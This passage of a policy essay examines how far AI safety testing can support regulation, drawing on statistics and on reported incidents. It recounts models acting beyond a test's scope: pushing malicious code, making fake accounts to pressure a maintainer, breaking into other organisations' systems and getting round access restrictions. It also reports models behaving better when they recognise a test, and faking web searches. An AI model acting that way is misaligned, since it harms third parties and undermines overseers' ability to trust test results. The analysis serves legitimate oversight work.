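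A test can also overstate how badly a model behaves, because a model may behave worse when it treats its surroundings as a simulation. In July 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking challenge that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network. AISI (2026) reports that in the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code.

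AISI's researchers recreated the challenge in a simulation to test whether the model had simply mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications for this. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, although the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

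Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model has recognised the test. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists part of this problem among its limitations, stating that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Testers can try to measure the effect by running several versions of the same task, some of which look much more like a test than others. If the model behaves the same way in all of them, whether it classifies the task as a test matters less. Companies could report this comparison with every safety score, and a regulator could require it without deciding what the score should be.

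### Single scores and the evaluation gap

A model can also pass a test by luck. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a study by Google researchers, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions come in groups of four that require the same skill, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The study also calculated how often each model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times in a row, and those five models averaged 85.8%.

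Small differences on the first measure became large ones on the second. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind when every answer had to be right. These figures don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed. But the same arithmetic applies to safeguards. If a model refuses a dangerous request 98% of the time, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who asks 16 times has a 28% chance of getting at least one answer.

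On average, about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right. Repeating a question exposes only the occasional failures, so testers have to write new questions to find more of the consistent ones.

Even a thorough test covers only the conditions that the testers create. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published by the OECD's AI policy site, identifies two main sources of the "evaluation gap" between test results and real-world performance. Some tests produce inflated scores, and some test environments differ too much from real ones.

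People also change models after testing. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes how researchers bypassed a model's safeguards by training it further on a few harmful examples, which could cost as little as $200. Better software tools can also add dangerous abilities. Testers can anticipate some of these changes by retraining the model and adding tools themselves, but they can't try every combination, and any result they publish describes the model as it was when they tested it.

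### When a test does harm

Making a test more realistic can make it more dangerous. AISI gave Mythos 5 internet access because a real attacker would have it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the test's scope that "impacted real people and organizations". AISI states that the incident caused no real-world harm. Both accounts could be right, since an attack can reach people without doing lasting damage. Still, AISI was fortunate that the maintainer did not accept the code.

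AISI paused its most dangerous hacking tests. By 1 October it had tightened controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designed the tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It was then able to resume most of its testing.

Anthropic had similar trouble with hacking tests that an outside partner built for it. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet, and in four cases it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and identified three of the incidents. The fourth went unnoticed for about seven months, from January until August, when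 Anthropic found it in a set of transcripts that the search had missed.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious cases. During tests and the company's own work, Claude got around access restrictions and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

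These cases weaken the claim that testing finds failures before they do harm, because the tests themselves created the danger. Skipping the tests would not have been safer, since the models would have had the same tendencies after release and many more opportunities to act on them. However, the hacking tests switched off safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally available models, so the rate of nine in 43 is a poor guide to ordinary use.

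Dangerous tests need their own safety rules, as laboratory work with dangerous microbes does. AISI holds that a test environment must prevent harm no matter how the model behaves. Legislators can require containment, live monitoring and prompt review of transcripts without knowing which failure the next test will reveal.

But testing a model without internet access can't reveal everything it would do with access, and a simulated internet may contain clues that make the model more likely to recognise a test. It is sensible to run the contained tests first and allow more realistic ones only for models that pass. This limits the danger but doesn't remove it, since a model may pass the contained tests only because it recognises them as tests.

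### Turning a finding into a requirement

When testers report a failure, a developer may fix that case and leave closely related ones alone. The questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, which come in groups of four, show how this could happen. In 61% to 85% of the groups where one of the 12 best models made any mistake, the model had trouble with just one question and answered the other three correctly every time. In one group on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question but seldom had difficulty with the rest.

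If one of four versions of a question caused a model to make a mistake, a regulator who tested one version at random would miss it three times out of four. Even if the regulator found it, the developer could train the model on that version, and nobody would know whether a fifth version, which no tester had written, still caused the same mistake.

There is little direct evidence of how often developers make such narrow fixes. Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have had better training or been better at recognising the test. Repeating the same test can't distinguish between these explanations, since both predict a better score.

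A regulator can make narrow fixes less useful by keeping some tests secret. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and held back the other 432. A regulator could publish a description of each failure and a few examples, then test models on other examples that developers have never seen. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, by contrast, knew every detail of their stress test and could take risks that the test measured badly.

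Secrecy makes it harder for a company to challenge a faulty test, and test writers make many mistakes. After checking that people could answer their questions, Kelly and colleagues still discarded 115 of the remaining 251 groups because of ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or similar faults. A developer whose model failed a required test of that quality would have a fair complaint. Independent reviewers could inspect the secret questions for the companies if they did not pass them on.

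A regulator should also prefer fixes that don't depend on the model's good behaviour, where these exist. In the payments example, retraining might teach the agent to leave the log alone only in situations that resemble the test, whereas removing its permission to edit the log works as long as that restriction holds, whatever the agent has learned. Such fixes are harder to find for a model that gives bad medical advice, because the developer can't take away its ability to answer and still have a useful product.

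### Keeping pace with new models

Testers can quickly run existing automated tests on a new model, but investigating an unfamiliar failure and building a good test for it take much longer. AISI identified its incident in July 2026 and published its investigation of the model's behaviour on 23 October. In the meantime, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Opus 5.5 later that month. By 12 November, people were discussing the safety results for Mythos 5.2.

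*Humanity's First Exam* finished collecting questions in late July and published its results in November. Sixteen of the 18 models in the study came out after that collection ended. The trial of novices doing laboratory work had the same problem.

Suppose a developer releases a new model every 10 weeks, and testers need 12 weeks to investigate a failure and design a test for it. If they discover the failure on the day the first model comes out, people will have used the second model for two weeks before the test is ready. The third model will be the first that testers can check for the failure before release.

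Old tests still have some value. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models available in the spring and summer had failed, and every autumn model showed weaknesses on them. Some failures evidently persist across generations, so a growing collection of tests is worth keeping. Such a collection is less useful for catching failures that appear only in more capable models. Anthropic lists the possibility that capabilities and tendencies will "change suddenly with scale" as another limitation of its risk assessment.

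More staff and better automation would shorten the delay. A law could also make each release wait until testers had finished. Testing would then keep pace with the models, but only because a rule had delayed their release. Without such a rule, testing might not keep up, so the claim that it can replace rules because it keeps up with the technology is partly circular.

### Watching models in use

Some critics of fixed limits think testing before release has much the same fault. In a commentary for Fortune, *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026), the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica argues that testers would have to anticipate every task, tool and setting a model might encounter, including tools not yet invented. He would instead centre regulation on continuous, independent assessment of deployed systems, keeping testing before release as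 a baseline. Duties would grow with a system's impact, autonomy and exposure, and companies that monitored their systems in good faith, disclosed incidents and fixed them quickly would have some legal protection.

Stoica compares this to how governments treat people. Everyone is capable of crime, but the law punishes people only for what they do. The comparison has limits. As Stoica acknowledges, governments restrict access to explosives before anyone has misused them and require doctors to qualify before they treat patients. A criminal's intentions also belong to one person, whereas a fault in a model is present in every copy that customers are using. Stoica chairs several technology companies, including Arena, which evaluates AI models, and so has a commercial interest in how governments regulate AI. The argument about unforeseeable uses is correct regardless.

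Monitoring works best for harms that are frequent, visible and reversible. If a customer-service model invents refund policies, the company can notice the complaints, compensate the customers and correct the model. Monitoring is much less useful against a harm that is complete before anyone notices it, such as help with making a biological weapon. Developers also can't monitor what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers.

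For some dangers, even testing just before release is too late. CFG points out that thieves could steal an unreleased model, or staff could release it by accident. Meta's LLaMA model spread in a way the company had not intended. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

CFG proposes that governments decide which systems are too risky to build and require guarantees of safety before development starts. Because the model wouldn't exist yet, these decisions would have to rest on theory or on experience with earlier models. Testing at intervals during training, and again before a company uses the model internally, would address part of the same danger with better evidence.

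Monitoring is also getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracks the properties that let one AI model monitor another and finds that many are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A government that shifted its effort from testing to monitoring would rely more on a method that may soon work less well.

Large-scale monitoring can still find things that testers overlook. After discovering its fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is some reassurance that the method works, though the search took place months after the first incident and covered one kind of failure that Anthropic already knew about.

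AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation after incidents as parts of the same job. Each can make up for some weaknesses in the others. An investigation gives testers a new failure to look for, and test results can show monitors which warning signs to watch for. The practical disagreement with Stoica is mostly about where to spend more money and effort, which should depend on the harm.

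Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, concludes from the limits of testing that countries must also harden their defences against AI. "Testing is good but clearly insufficient," he said in September (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). Hardening could include repairing vulnerable software before attackers exploit it. Hardening helps against stolen and foreign models that no domestic tester has examined, and it doesn't require anyone to predict which model will cause trouble. It helps less against dangers for which no good defence exists.

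### Who can insist on a test

Developers can currently decline many of these tests. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI have voluntary testing arrangements with the US government, and that the framework President Trump ordered in June is also voluntary.

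Outside reviewers also depend on what a company lets them see and publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, reviews the August assessment using only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future. Readers of such a review still have to trust that the company would have allowed a harsher one.

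Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because incidents during testing had made the company less certain. The tests changed Anthropic's assessment, as supporters of stress-testing would hope, but the company then decided for itself that a low risk was acceptable.

When testing is voluntary, a company may share more with testers who can't punish it, and testers can change their methods without waiting for a regulator's approval. AISI says it isn't seeking to mandate requirements, and wants to work with industry on good practice that could later inform formal standards. That is a reasonable way to improve methods that are still immature. But it gives the public little protection from a developer that refuses to take part, or one that quits when a test threatens an important release.

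A testing law would need to name the developers it covers and say when they must submit a model, what access testers get, how long they have and who may publish the results. Besides these process rules, legislators would also have to give a regulator the power to delay a model that fails. The regulator needs some standard for an unacceptable result, even if it is open-ended and applied case by case. Stress-testing can therefore remove the need for a permanent numerical limit, but legislators must still require the tests and someone must still judge what to do with the results.

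The law would also have to cover failures by the testers. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, AISI had suspended its most dangerous hacking tests, so it could not have run the full set on the model even if Anthropic had asked. Legislators would need to decide in advance whether a release must then wait or another approved tester can take over.

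## What a test record shows about failures nobody has seen

A regulator will often have a test record with no serious failures, because developers fix the failures they find and the most serious ones are usually too rare to appear. The regulator can still use such a record to put an upper limit on how often an unseen failure could occur, if the tests are a fair sample of real use. AI tests rarely meet that condition, but the calculations are easier to follow if we assume at first that they do.

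### When every test is clean

Suppose a model has an unknown probability *p* of failing in any one trial, such as a single conversation, and that the trials are independent, so one result doesn't affect the next. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the model has a 90% chance of passing 100 trials but only about a 5% chance of passing 3,000. A clean run of 3,000 would therefore be surprising if the failure rate were that high. Statisticians commonly draw the line at 5%, and call the corresponding failure rate the 95% upper bound. To find it for any number of trials, set the expression above equal to 0.05 and take natural logarithms:

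*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three.

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 0.03%. If people use the model 100 million times a day, that rate would mean 30,000 failures a day.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with 100 million uses |
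|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far lower than the upper bound, or zero, but the record can't show that. The bound will sometimes be wrong. If 20 developers each submit a model that fails 0.03% of the time, on average one of those models will get through 10,000 trials without a failure. A developer who keeps retesting such a model on fresh trials is more likely than not to get a clean run within 14 attempts, so a regulator needs to see the results of every run.

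One failure raises the upper bound from about 3/*n* to 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to 6.3/*n*. A clean record is therefore only somewhat better evidence of safety than a record with one failure, though the public would probably see them very differently.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to do that. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the company would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

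Engineers had met the problem earlier in aviation, where some equipment must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior opinion of a program should conclude after it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. They found that the chance of it running for another *t* hours is

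*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, an observer should expect an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. Before the observer can expect an even chance of it lasting another billion hours, the program must run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing.

An observer who starts with other evidence, such as the success of similar products, can be more confident, but the gain is limited. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nobody knew anything about it beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds again at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). By that formula, a company that has built ten safe models has an 11 in 12 chance of building a safe eleventh. Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes the new model resembles the old ones.

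Repeated stress-testing improves a system as testers fix the failures they find, but with diminishing returns, because common faults tend to appear first. In one military command system that Littlewood and Strigini discuss, the average time between failures rose 3.7-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost 12-fold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

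In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long testers would wait to see a failure in software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The average wait would be 1.1 million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They also extrapolated from the rate at which an experimental program improved as testers removed its bugs. To meet the aviation standard, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

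These waiting times depend on how many copies of the system run at once. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones (*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, 2025) called the 400-year figure "silly" because 100,000 cars driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the same distance in 14 years. The objection is stronger for AI, since a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. If each trial cost one cent, 300 million trials would cost $3 million, which a frontier developer could easily afford.

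But somebody has to judge the results. If a program does the judging and wrongly reports a failure once in 10,000 trials, people will have 30,000 false alarms to check. If the program can't recognise a certain kind of failure, more trials won't reveal it. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point when they returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They wrote that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, so the doubt had shifted to whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the method of judging the answers. They also denied having set a numerical limit for all systems. What testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing somebody will pay for.

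### When new failure modes keep appearing

Testers of a frontier model often have a list of failure modes, some of which they have seen many times and others only once. They would like to know the chance that the next trial will show a mode that isn't on the list. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed an estimate for this kind of problem while breaking German codes in the Second World War:

chance of an unseen mode ≈ number of modes seen exactly once / *n*.

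To see why this works, we can pick one trial at random and treat it as the last. It would have revealed a new mode only if its mode appears nowhere else in the record, and the share of such trials is the number of modes seen once divided by *n*. The same result follows from algebra, since a mode with probability *p* appears exactly once in *n* trials with probability *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). Summing this over all modes and dividing by *n* gives the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), which is the average total probability of the modes still unseen after *n* − 1 trials.

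The method also works when testers count only the outcomes that interest them, such as failures. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) uses it this way and shows that, on average, the estimate is too high by at most 1/*n*.

Suppose 12 failure modes each appear exactly once in 10,000 trials. The estimated chance that the next trial will show an unlisted failure mode is then 0.12%, or about one in 830. After 20,000 trials, the testers have seen some of those modes again, and only three modes in the whole record have appeared just once. The estimate is now 0.015%, or about one in 6,700. At 100 million uses a day, the estimated number of daily uses that show an unlisted failure mode falls from 120,000 to 15,000.

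This fall suggests that the list is becoming more complete. If 1% of trials fail, the share of failures that are new to the testers has dropped from 12% to 1.5%. More tests of the same kind will now find little, so the testers should probably write different ones. The number of remaining failure modes can't be determined from the estimate, because a total of 0.015% could come from one mode with that probability or from 1,500 modes that each occur once in ten million trials.

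Software engineers use the same estimate when they test a program with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats this testing like an ecologist's search for new species, where a species might be a particular error or a part of the program that an input runs. Testers can then estimate the remaining risk without knowing how many species exist. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if no error has appeared, the estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose one. The first error would itself be a new species, so it can't be more likely than a new species of any kind. Testers can also project how far this risk would fall with a given number of extra tests.

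Deciding what counts as a new species is harder in AI. Testers could treat deleting a log entry and editing one as separate failure modes or as two examples of tampering with records. If each has appeared once, counting them separately adds two to the number of modes seen once, while combining them adds nothing because the combined mode has appeared twice. A developer could therefore lower the estimate by defining its failure modes more broadly. The regulator should settle the definitions before testing begins, though it will have to add to them when something unexpected happens.

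### Margins of error

The known worst-case error bounds are too loose to be useful at these sample sizes. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), a paper on why language models invent facts, cites a bound on how far the total probability of unseen outcomes can stray from its average. The chance of a deviation of *ε* or more is at most *e*^(−*ε*²*n*), where *n* is the number of trials. With 10,000 trials, this limits the chance of a deviation of 1.7 percentage points or more to 5%, but 1.7 points is about 14 times the estimate of 0.12%. With 20,000 trials, the deviation at the same 5% limit is 1.2 points, about 80 times the new estimate.

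*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) finds that the worst average squared error of the Good-Turing estimate is between 0.608/*n* and 0.617/*n*. For 10,000 trials, the square root of that error is about 0.8 percentage points, which is too large to be useful.

Both results have to cover every possible pattern of outcomes, including cases in which nearly every trial shows something new. When failures are rare, the estimate usually varies much less. A common approximation puts its standard error at √(*s* + 2*d*)/*n*, where *s* is the number of modes seen once, *d* is the number seen twice and *n* is the number of trials. If five modes have been seen twice at both points, the 95% range is about 0.03% to 0.21% after 10,000 trials and zero to 0.05% after 20,000. The ranges overlap slightly. The fall is probably real, but a regulator couldn't be confident that it was eightfold.

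The approximation also depends on assumptions about how common the unseen failure modes are. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that without such assumptions, no method of estimating their total probability is guaranteed to have a percentage error that shrinks toward zero as the sample grows.

Testers can avoid most of this difficulty by freezing the list after 10,000 trials and running 10,000 more. Each new trial either shows an unlisted mode or doesn't, so the reasoning behind the rule of three applies. If none of the new trials shows an unlisted mode, the upper bound on the chance of one is 0.03%. If four do, the bound is about 0.09%. Both bounds are higher than 0.015%, but they are much easier to defend.

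### Forecasting rare behaviour

A pass-or-fail result leaves out some information, because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a small chance of complying if someone sends the same request again. Jones, Tong and colleagues call this chance the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They measure it for every query in a small test, then use the highest probabilities to forecast the highest one among the far larger number of queries a model receives after release.

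Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by roughly the same factor, and the forecast relies on this regularity. In the invented example below, testers measure the first two values, find that the logarithm has shrunk by a quarter, and assume that it will shrink by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
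|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1 million | 5.4% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies extremes such as record floods, gives reasons to expect a straight line under fairly general conditions.

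They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each. Across all sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts of the worst query's probability were within a factor of ten of the true value. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the share was 86%. Some forecasts missed by much more, and the average error across all of them was about 50-fold. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from typical queries instead of the most extreme ones.

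A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the forecasts indicate dangers that a pass-or-fail test would miss. They also show that total risk can be high even when no single query is likely to produce dangerous instructions.

The study's forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as its test. A widely used model can receive billions of queries a day, so a developer with a test of 1,000 queries would have to extrapolate much further. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but checking that would be prohibitively expensive.

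Later researchers have tried to improve the measurements. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a more precise way to estimate the probability of a single rare output, which could supply better inputs for the forecasts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful queries to reliably predict the worst risk in the other 70%. That is encouraging, but the second group was only a little over twice the size of the first. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains AI agents so that a small sample of tasks gives a better forecast of their worst failures. A regulator might reasonably prefer a model whose failures are easier to forecast, as long as those failures are no worse.

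The most realistic test so far comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and had the new model write the next reply. A grading program then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and after the release the researchers compared the predicted rates with the real ones. OpenAI has begun using the method before releases, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

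Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many. They blame most of their largest errors on differences between the simulation and the live product, which engineers may be able to fix.

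On average, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. They did better for behaviour that changed substantially, which is where a regulator most needs a forecast.

Before checking the results, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic, the lowest rate they expected to detect. Their audit found none. But at 100 million uses a day, a rate of 0.003% would mean 3,000 cases a day. They add that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

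Testers can look for failures nobody has seen by choosing conversations where a failure is more likely, then correcting the measured rate for that choice. If the chosen conversations make a failure 1,000 times as likely, and it occurs five times in 10,000 trials, the ordinary rate is about five in ten million. This works only if the testers know the factor of 1,000 and already have some idea of where the failure will occur.

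### Tests that differ from real use

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble use and that the system stays the same. In the exchange that Derek Jones quotes, Lorenzo Strigini accepts that such assumptions are normally wrong, but thinks it is useful to check whether a safety claim would hold even in the best conditions. If 10,000 trials can't support a claim when every assumption is true, they also can't support it when some are false.

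Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that test results can't predict how an AI model will behave in new situations, because nobody has a causal theory that connects the two. A regulator knows from physics that a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 kilometres an hour will also protect them at 30, but has no comparable theory for a chatbot inside a children's toy. If every dangerous request in the toy's safety test contained the word "help" and none of the safe ones did, the model could pass by refusing any request with that word. It could then explain how to build a bomb to a child who asked without using the word.

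A random sample of real conversations can show how often a model fails in similar conversations without any theory of why it fails, just as a pollster doesn't need a theory of voting. The forecasts by Williams and colleagues are fairly good evidence that this works. So Stanovsky and colleagues go too far when they conclude that no test, however large, can show how a model will behave, and that people should have to oversee AI in high-risk uses. Their argument is much stronger for tests that people write themselves, and for new uses unlike any past conversation.

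The choice of conversations affects the accuracy of forecasts even within ordinary chat. When Williams and colleagues replaced recent traffic with public conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error of their forecasts rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Forecasts from public conversations may still be accurate enough for outside researchers, who usually can't see a company's private data.

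Trials can also be less independent than they look. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses 7,725 queries, which consist of 309 questions in 25 wordings each. If a model had no failures on a test like this, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.04% on its failure rate. But if the model always treats different wordings of a question alike, the test contains only 309 independent trials, and the bound is about 1%.

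### Attackers who search for failures

The rule of three applies to ordinary use of a model, but attackers search for inputs that get past its safeguards. One such phrase might turn up by chance only once in a billion conversations, so almost any random test would miss it. Once an attacker finds and publishes it, though, thousands of people can use it every day. Jones and colleagues come closer to measuring this danger by forecasting the worst query, but they didn't study attackers who adapt their requests to the model's answers.

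For attacks, it makes more sense to count the hours that skilled people spend searching. If Littlewood and Strigini's formula applies, and a red team has searched for 500 hours without success, there is an even chance that equally skilled attackers will succeed within another 500. If attackers around the world spend 50,000 hours, the chance that all of them fail is 500/50,500, or about 1%. The formula assumes that attackers don't improve with practice, so the real chance may be even lower.

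### Models that change or recognise tests

A test record describes one version of a model. Suppose a failure appears in the 6,000th trial, the developer retrains the model to remove it, and the next 4,000 trials are clean. The new version's record is only those 4,000 trials, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.075%. The earlier trials count only if the developer can show that retraining changed nothing else. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad fix can make a program.

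Failure rates can also change when the model doesn't. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more during one model's period of use than between that model and its successor. OpenAI's changes to the instructions it gave the model may have been part of the cause. A regulator should therefore treat the rate measured in one month as a rough guide to the rate in the next.

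AISI and Anthropic suspect that some models behave better in tests they recognise, which would make the effective sample smaller. If a model recognises 90% of 10,000 tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 1,000 provide evidence about real use, and the upper bound rises from 0.03% to 0.3%. If it recognises 99% of the tests, the bound is 3%. Simulated conversations should reduce this problem. A separate program classified only about 5% of them as tests, about the same share as for real conversations, compared with almost all of OpenAI's traditional tests.

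### Failures of unequal severity

These calculations count an invented refund policy and instructions for a biological weapon as one failure each. If one model makes a $10 mistake once in 1,000 uses, and another causes $1 billion of damage once in ten million, the average cost per use is one cent for the first and $100 for the second. But in 10,000 trials, the first model will almost certainly fail several times, while the second has a 99.9% chance of never failing.

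Testers can keep a separate record for each level of severity, but the evidence will be weakest for the worst harms. With self-driving cars, about four million miles without an injury are enough to show that a car injures people no more often than human drivers do, but the same distance without a death is still compatible with a death rate almost 70 times the human rate.

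## How a regulator can decide on incomplete test evidence

No test record can rule out every unseen failure, so a regulator who waits for complete evidence will never decide. But a failed test and a passed test support different decisions. If a bank's payments agent deletes the log entry for a failed payment in one test, the testers know it can do that. If it leaves the log alone in 10,000 tests, they know only that it seldom deletes entries under those conditions, not what it will do with a different tool, a longer task or a customer trying to mislead it.

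A regulator can impose duties as soon as a model fails a test. The developer might have to save the transcripts, tell the regulator, keep the model at its present scale and let outsiders try to reproduce the result. Test writers make mistakes, so the first duties should be ones that do little harm if the alarm is false. Withdrawing a model that a million people use at work would do far more harm, and can usually wait a few days while testers repeat the result, but it shouldn't wait if the next failure could kill people.

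Passing a test justifies permission only for uses close to those tested. The regulator might let the bank use the tested version of the agent, with the same tools, for payments below $1,000, for 90 days. The bank would need new evidence before it raised the limit or connected the agent to its customers' e-mail.

### The claim and the burden of proof

The claim that a model is safe can be tested only if it specifies a system, a use, a harm and a level of risk. An example is "this version hides fewer than one payment in 10,000 from the bank's supervisors". Companies have begun to make claims roughly like this. In a 2025 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible", and extended the claim to future models only within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The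 scope is useful, but "very low" doesn't specify the level of risk.

The claim should also cover how the company uses the model internally. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must address risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. Some proposals would require a company to release a model publicly three to nine months before using it for its own research. Lorica (2026) doubts in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that this would help, because customers' use of a model may show little about what it would do inside a lab. A company that wants to use a model to build its successor needs tests of the model in that role.

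The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a law forbids the release of a model that causes a certain harm more than once in 10,000 uses, and a model doesn't cause it in 10,000 trials. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one in 3,300. If the developer must prove that the rate is below the limit, it can't release the model yet. If the regulator must prove that the rate is above the limit, the developer can release the model, because trials in which no harm occurred can't prove that.

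The burden of proof should usually fall on the developer, which has the model, the logs and the computers, and can run another 20,000 trials more cheaply than anyone else. This argument is weaker when no affordable amount of testing could prove the claim. For example, a law that requires a developer to prove its model will never help an attacker is in effect a ban, and legislators who want a ban should openly debate whether to impose one.

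### Safety cases

A developer that bears the burden of proof can meet it with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Each operator has to identify what could go wrong on its own platform and explain why its precautions are sufficient, so the regulator doesn't have to write a single set of rules that covers every platform.

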